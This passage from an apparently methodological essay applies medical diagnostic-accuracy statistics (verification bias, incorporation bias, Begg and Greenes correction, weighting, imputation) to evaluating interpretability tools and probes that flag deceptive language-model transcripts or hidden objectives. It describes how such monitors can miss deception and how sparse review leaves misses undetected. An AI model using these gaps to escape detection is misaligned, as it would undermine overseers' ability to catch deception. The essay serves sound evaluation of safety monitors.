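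The experiment also has a different target condition from an audit. A tool that cannot predict the effect of renaming a parameter might still detect a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is a proxy, since anyone who can edit the prompt does not need a prediction. They argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a behaviour. Such failure is a reason to doubt a tool's explanations of particular behaviours, but it is weaker evidence about whether the tool can detect hidden objectives.

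They also questioned whether auditors need a verbaliser to think of the right explanation. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with one, including the Russian replies to English prompts, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. The published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the explanations when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have contained hints. Their reference standard was the explanation the verbaliser had suggested, so the exercise shows that the explanations were easy to guess but doesn't establish whether they were correct.

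### Agreement with earlier human explanations

Another possible outside check is whether an automated system reaches the same conclusions as earlier researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published circuit studies. One of the tasks in those studies was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The earlier researchers had identified the components involved, mostly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and grouped them by function.

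An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran its own experiments and described what each component does. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but GPT-5 had just two to seven published descriptions to choose from. With two, a random choice would be right half the time.

Like catalogued feature labels, the published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One study described an attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent did not consistently find this pattern, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous word or word fragment received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent scored against the published description would lose marks for giving a more accurate one.

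A more serious problem is that the agent may have memorized the answers. Claude could list the components in the Mary and John circuit and what each one does without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. This is the reverse of incorporation, because the reference standard has influenced the index test. The closest parallel is scoring a probe on its own training examples, and the similar remedy here is to use circuits whose explanations nobody has published.

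To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell substantially, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. The stable accuracy at lower levels could mean that the agent was using memory or that it could still detect the real pattern among the scrambled results.

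Agreement on the final answer also doesn't measure how well a system did the research. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results scored about as well as the agent, even though only the agent could run experiments to test its ideas on new sentences.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They use this to score a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03, and the experts' grouping scored 0.21.

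The effect of a swap does not depend on anyone's explanation, so the score avoids incorporation bias. But it measures only whether the heads belong together, and a correct group would score just as well with a completely wrong description. Haklay and colleagues also suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs. Reporting that run's score as the system's accuracy would be circular selection. On one task, the agent's average score was −0.02 and its best run scored 0.30.

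## How to check unflagged cases and correct the estimates

Outside a testbed, nobody has a record of which models or transcripts have the target condition, so researchers who want to know a tool's sensitivity have to check some of the cases it did not flag. Statistical corrections are useful only if researchers have made these checks.

The choice of design can change the estimates substantially. Catalog of Bias cites a meta-analysis of stool tests for bowel cancer in which estimated sensitivity was 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it. Estimated specificity was 88% and 96%, respectively. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, but both differences are in the direction that partial verification would produce.

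### Whole models: check all of them

De Groot and colleagues advise investigators to verify as many results as they can, preferably all. With whole models, verifying all of them is often the only way to answer the question.

In the earlier example, a developer screened 40 models, investigated the six that the screen flagged, and found two hidden objectives. If the developer now investigates a random ten of the other 34 and finds nothing, as many as seven of the 34 could still have a hidden objective, because a random ten would miss all seven about 6% of the time. The screen's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 2/9, or 22%. Investigating a random 17 of the 34 and finding nothing would only raise that lower limit to 2/6, or 33%.

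Investigators should also spend the same amount of time on each model and follow the same plan, whether or not the screen flagged it. If they spend a month on flagged models and a day on the rest, they have replaced partial verification with differential verification.

### Transcripts: check a random sample

When there are many thousands of transcripts, too many to read, checking a random sample of the unflagged ones is enough if the team records the sampling rate. A computer should draw the sample so that reviewers' hunches don't affect it.

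How checks are spread across test scores can matter more than how many there are. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. The test's true area under the curve was 0.75. In one version, investigators checked 10% of people, and the chance of a check rose only from 6% for the lowest scores to 14% for the highest. In another, they checked 60% of people but almost nobody with a low score. In the version with fewer checks, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.68 and 0.82, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 in the version with more.

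In the running example, the reviewers read all 150 flagged transcripts and a random 85 of the 850 unflagged ones. If they only wanted to estimate sensitivity, it would be better to read a random 75 of the flagged transcripts and 160 of the unflagged ones. This takes the same amount of reading but reduces the uncertainty by about a quarter, because misses are much harder to find than correct flags.

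### A trial that offered everyone a biopsy

Prostate cancer screening is a good precedent for checking unflagged cases. The index test measures the blood level of a protein called PSA, and doctors normally recommend a biopsy only when the level is high. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or older whose PSA was at most 3.0 nanograms per millilitre. Doctors recommended a biopsy if PSA later rose above 4.0 or a physical examination was abnormal. After seven years, they also recommended one for every man not yet diagnosed with cancer.

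Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, analysed 8,575 men who had taken a placebo. Of the 5,587 who had at least one biopsy, 1,225 had cancer. A PSA cutoff of 4.1 had a sensitivity of only 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men with cancer in the placebo group had normal PSA and normal examinations throughout the trial. Doctors would ordinarily have had no reason to biopsy these men.

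The 20.5% sensitivity estimate is imperfect. About a third of the men had no biopsy and may have differed from the others. The trial also excluded men who started with a high PSA, whose cancers the test finds most easily, so sensitivity in an unscreened population is probably higher.

Whether an unflagged case counts as a miss also depends on how the target condition is defined. Zepf relays a caution in *Tips from Other Journals* that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically important. Ankerst and colleagues' results fit this caution, since the area under the curve was 0.68 for any cancer but 0.83 for the highest grades. Reviewers who read unflagged transcripts will likewise find some trivial evasions, and should decide beforehand whether those count as deception.

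### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes' correction turns the checked cases back into an estimate of the full table, which reverses the distortion described earlier. In the running example, the reviewers find 60 deceptive transcripts among the 150 flagged ones and 4 among the 85 they sampled from the unflagged ones. They read one unflagged transcript in ten, so each of the 4 stands for ten:

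| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Unflagged, as checked | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Unflagged, estimated | 40 | 810 | 850 |

Corrected sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and corrected specificity is 810/(810 + 90), or 90%. Counting only the checked transcripts gave 94% and 47%.

The general formulas also cover studies that check only some of the flagged cases. Let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and let f and u be the shares of the checked cases in each group that have the target condition. Then

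corrected sensitivity = F·f / (F·f + U·u)

corrected specificity = U·(1 − u) / (U·(1 − u) + F·(1 − f)).

Cronin and Vickers give an example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Based on the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After correcting for the patients who were not biopsied, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

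Random sampling removes the bias but leaves a lot of chance variation. A sample of 85 contains four misses on average, but about 97% of such samples contain between one and eight. One miss would give a corrected sensitivity of 86%, and eight would give 43%.

Reviewers will also be unable to classify some transcripts. If they found 4 deceptive transcripts, 71 honest ones and 10 they could not classify, sensitivity would be 60% if all ten were honest and 30% if all ten were deceptive. Leaving out the ten would mean assuming they are like the others, which is unlikely. Reporting both limits is better.

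### When some unflagged cases get more attention

A team may prefer to focus its checks on the unflagged transcripts most likely to be bad. This is fine if the team records each transcript's probability of being chosen. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each checked transcript as one divided by that probability, so a transcript with a one-in-twenty chance of being chosen counts as 20.

Suppose an automatic grader marks 50 of the 850 unflagged transcripts as suspicious, and 20 of the 40 misses are among them. Reviewers read all 50, plus a random 40 of the other 800. They find the 20 misses among the suspicious transcripts and, on average, one in the random sample. Each miss in the random sample counts as 20 because reviewers read only one in 20 of those transcripts. The weighted total is 20 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 40, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60%.

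If the analysts forgot how the reviewers had chosen the transcripts, they would scale up 21 misses in 90 readings to about 198 in 850 and estimate sensitivity at 23%. The weights prevent this error, but they also make the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. About one time in three, the 40 ordinary transcripts would contain no misses, and the estimate would be 75%.

It is better to use a weak grader to guide the sampling of unflagged transcripts than to let it decide which ones are deceptive. Its mistakes then make the sampling less efficient but don't bias the estimate, because people still judge every sampled transcript. If a study has to use two reference standards, de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each.

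Multiple imputation fills in the missing verdicts instead of reweighting existing ones. Analysts use the checked transcripts to fit a statistical model that predicts deception from everything on record, such as the flag, the topic and the length of the conversation. If the model gives an unchecked transcript a 5% chance of being deceptive, they randomly label it deceptive with that probability. They repeat this to make many completed datasets, calculate sensitivity and specificity in each, and average the results. The variation in results between datasets shows how much uncertainty the missing verdicts add.

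Weighting requires a good account of how reviewers chose cases, while imputation requires a good prediction of the missing verdicts. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a "doubly robust" method that combines the two and works as long as either the account or the prediction is good.

### The assumption behind the corrections

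All of these methods assume that, among cases with the same recorded information, those with the target condition are as likely to be checked as those without it. Statisticians call the missing verdicts "missing at random" when this holds. A team knows that it holds if they let a computer draw the sample, but they usually can't confirm it when reanalysing somebody else's reviews, because the assumption concerns information that nobody recorded.

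Arifin and Yusof show how much correcting for unverified cases can change the estimates. In their data, 2,688 patients had a heart scan, but only 471 of them had the more invasive test that served as the reference standard.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| A model in which disease itself can affect who is checked | 71.2% | 64.4% |

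Begg and Greenes' method and multiple imputation agree closely, but that isn't evidence that they are right, because both rely on the same assumption and the same few missed cases. Doctors checked only 44 of the 1,265 patients with a negative scan and found disease in five, so those five represent about 144 patients with disease. The model in the last row replaces that assumption with others about how disease and checking are related, which are just as hard to test. The safest conclusion is that sensitivity was well below 97.5%.

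When nobody knows how reviewers chose cases, analysts can try a range of possibilities. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that does this by varying how much more likely a diseased case was to be checked than a healthy one with the same test result. Here is the calculation for the running example, if reviewers chose the 85 unflagged transcripts themselves and found 4 misses:

| Chance of reading a deceptive unflagged transcript, relative to an honest one | Estimated misses | Corrected sensitivity |
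|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 76 | 44% |
| Equally likely | 40 | 60% |
| Twice as likely | 20 | 75% |

Reviewers with good instincts would be in the bottom row. Reviewers who avoided long transcripts could be in the top row, if those transcripts contain more deception.

If reviewers read no unflagged transcripts, correction can't make up for the missing checks, and the analysts need another source for the total number of deceptive transcripts. Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method for this situation, which calculates accuracy from an estimate of how common the disease is. In the running example, assuming that 10% of transcripts are deceptive gives a sensitivity of 60%, and assuming 30% gives 20%, so the result is reliable only if the assumed prevalence is accurate.

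### When misses are rare

A random sample may contain no misses even when the full set contains many. In Cronin and Vickers' example, changing the number of misses by one or two has a surprisingly large effect:

| Misses found in 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

They found the same instability in published work. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the reference examination, and there were no misses among them. A single miss would have lowered the estimate to 70%. The corrected sensitivity of 65% in Miller and colleagues' heart-scan study was more stable because it was based on 32 misses. With 25 or 40 misses, the estimate would have been 68% or 62%.

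The study of the virus test gave no confidence interval, and bootstrapping, a common way to calculate one, would not have helped. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to measure how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no misses, none of the new samples will either, so the estimate will be 100% every time.

Cronin and Vickers also discuss a PSA study in which 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. The corrected area under the curve was 0.86 for men under 60. Apparently no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9, and they estimate that finding one such cancer would have lowered the area to 0.78. Using data from the prostate trial, they suggest that the true number of such cancers was well over 100. In that trial, the area was only 0.70 for men under 70. The two groups were different, but the corrected figure was probably much too high.

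Monitoring a deployed model could produce an extreme version of this problem. Suppose a probe leaves 100,000 transcripts unflagged, and reviewers read a random 300 of them and find nothing wrong. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, the probability of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, up to about 1,000 bad transcripts could remain. When reviewers find no bad transcripts, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same upper limit, here 3/300, or 1%.

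If the probe also has 50 confirmed catches, its sensitivity could be as low as 50/1,050, or about 5%. Reading more transcripts helps slowly:

| Unflagged transcripts read, all harmless | Bad transcripts that could remain | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | About 300 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 64% |
| 40,000 | 5 | 91% |

These are worst cases, and a sensitivity of 100% also fits every row. The sample of 300 still shows that probably at least 99% of the unflagged transcripts are harmless. That may be all a developer needs to know if an occasional missed lie does little damage, but it is not enough to support a claim that the probe catches most deception.

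Reading more of the transcripts that a second, unrelated tool flags as suspicious can uncover misses faster, as long as every other transcript still has some chance of being selected. Model organisms can supply known positive cases with less work, but sensitivity measured on them may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

### Why reweighting cannot repair incorporation

These corrections change how much each checked case counts, but they don't change its verdict. With incorporation bias, the verdicts themselves are the problem.

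The earlier rule counted a transcript as deceptive if either the tool or a behavioural check was positive. All 1,000 transcripts had a verdict, so each has a weight of one, and reweighting leaves sensitivity at 84% and specificity at 100%.

To fix this, the team needs a verdict that does not depend on the tool. If the team stored each component's result separately, it can remove the tool from the rule and score the tool against the behavioural check alone, which gives 60% and 88% in that example. If people gave the verdicts after seeing the tool's output, nobody can work out what they would otherwise have decided, so other reviewers have to read the transcripts without the output. They can read a random sample, and Begg and Greenes' correction will then work on their verdicts.

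Reviewers who receive only flagged transcripts know that the tool flagged every one, even if its scores are hidden. To blind them, the team should mix flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order and remove any highlighting the tool added. People investigating a whole model may eventually need the tool's leads, but they can record a verdict before seeing them.

Labelling transcripts without the tool loses evidence. In the example, the tool and the check together find 88 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, whereas the check alone finds 70. A team deciding which transcripts to act on should therefore use both. It needs separate labels, made without the tool, only to measure how good the tool is. Those labels may contain more errors, but the errors will not automatically make the tool look better than it is.

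#### Definitions, features and thresholds

The team should also define the behaviour before anyone sees the tool's results. Suppose 30 of the tool's 90 false alarms turn out to be evasive answers, and the team then decides to count evasion as deception. Positive predictive value rises from 40% to 60%, and sensitivity from 60% to 90/130, or 69%. The broader definition may be sensible, but the team has applied it only to flagged transcripts. If the unflagged transcripts contain another 60 evasive answers, sensitivity under the new definition is 90/190, or 47%.

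Choosing features and thresholds on one set of data and testing them on another prevents circular selection, but the data has to be split at the right level. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, reviewed AI systems that classify photographs of tongues and recorded whether each study had split its data by patient or only by image. If photographs of one patient appear in both sets, a system can do well by recognising the patient. Transcripts from the same model or scenario can cause a similar problem if they appear in both sets.

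### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

Sometimes there is no independent check. Huang and colleagues faced this in traditional Chinese medicine, where the national criteria for classifying stroke patients into syndromes include signs seen on the tongue. A study that tests tongue signs against those criteria therefore has incorporation bias.

One group of signs had a pooled specificity of 97%, and finding one multiplied the odds of the syndrome by 31. But Huang and colleagues treat all their estimates as exploratory measures of agreement with existing ways of classifying patients, not as validated accuracy. They ask for new studies in which experts diagnose the syndrome without using the tongue sign under test. This is the right reading, but the review still prints the figures under the headings "sensitivity" and "specificity", so anyone who copies only the table will miss the warning.

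Interpretability researchers could do the same when the only available verdict comes from a panel that used the tool. They could report how many flagged and unflagged cases the tool and the panel agreed on, without calling the result "accuracy". The agreement would still be inflated, though, and would not show how well the tool would agree with a panel that had not seen its output.

Agreement with an independent panel is more useful, even if the panel is often wrong. A probe that nearly always gives the same verdict as the panel could replace it at a much lower cost. But agreement could never show that the probe is better than the panel.

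### What a biased study can still show

A test that scores badly despite a bias in its favour is probably a poor one. Kohn and colleagues apply this reasoning to studies with unusually easy comparison cases. If a test gives many false alarms in healthy medical students, it will probably give even more in patients whose other illnesses resemble the disease. Similarly, a deception probe that flags a third of ordinary recipe requests is unlikely to have good specificity on tense negotiations.

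Checking flagged transcripts more often than unflagged ones lowers the measured specificity. If reviewers checked flagged transcripts ten times as often, with nothing else affecting the choice, and specificity among the checked transcripts was 80%, the apparent odds would be 4 to 1. The true odds would be ten times that, or 40 to 1, which gives a true specificity of about 98%.

Both arguments fail if the direction of the bias is uncertain. Incorporation may not inflate a tool's measured accuracy if the rest of the reference standard is poor. Checking mainly the cases where a tool and a panel disagree can make a good tool look useless, so a low specificity from such a study is weak evidence about the tool's quality.

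Incomplete checking can also give a limit on a figure rather than an estimate. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 55 had angiography, which found clots in five. None of the other 76 developed a clot during follow-up. The investigators presented the negative predictive value of 126/131, or 96%, as an upper limit, because angiography might have found clots in some of the 76. If it had found clots at the same rate as in the 55, the negative predictive value would have been about 91%.

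The same reasoning gives an upper limit for sensitivity. In the running example, reviewers confirmed 60 deceptive transcripts among the flagged ones. If they then read some unflagged transcripts, chosen by instinct, and find 20 more deceptive ones, sensitivity is at most 60/80, or 75%. This limit holds however they chose what to read. An unsystematic search can therefore disprove a claim of 95% sensitivity but not support it.

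### What to report

Readers can judge most of these problems for themselves if a study of an interpretability tool states the following:

- what counts as a case, and how many separate models and scenarios the cases come from
- the definition of the target condition, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the tool's output
- the rule or threshold for a flag, and which data the team used to choose it
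- how many cases the tool flagged and did not flag, and how many of each group reviewers checked
- how the team chose the unflagged cases to check, with the sampling rate if there was one
- which reference standard each group received, and how many cases it left undecided
- whether the tool, its leads or a closely related model influenced any verdict
- the uncorrected counts, the number of misses actually found, and any corrected estimate with its confidence interval and assumptions.
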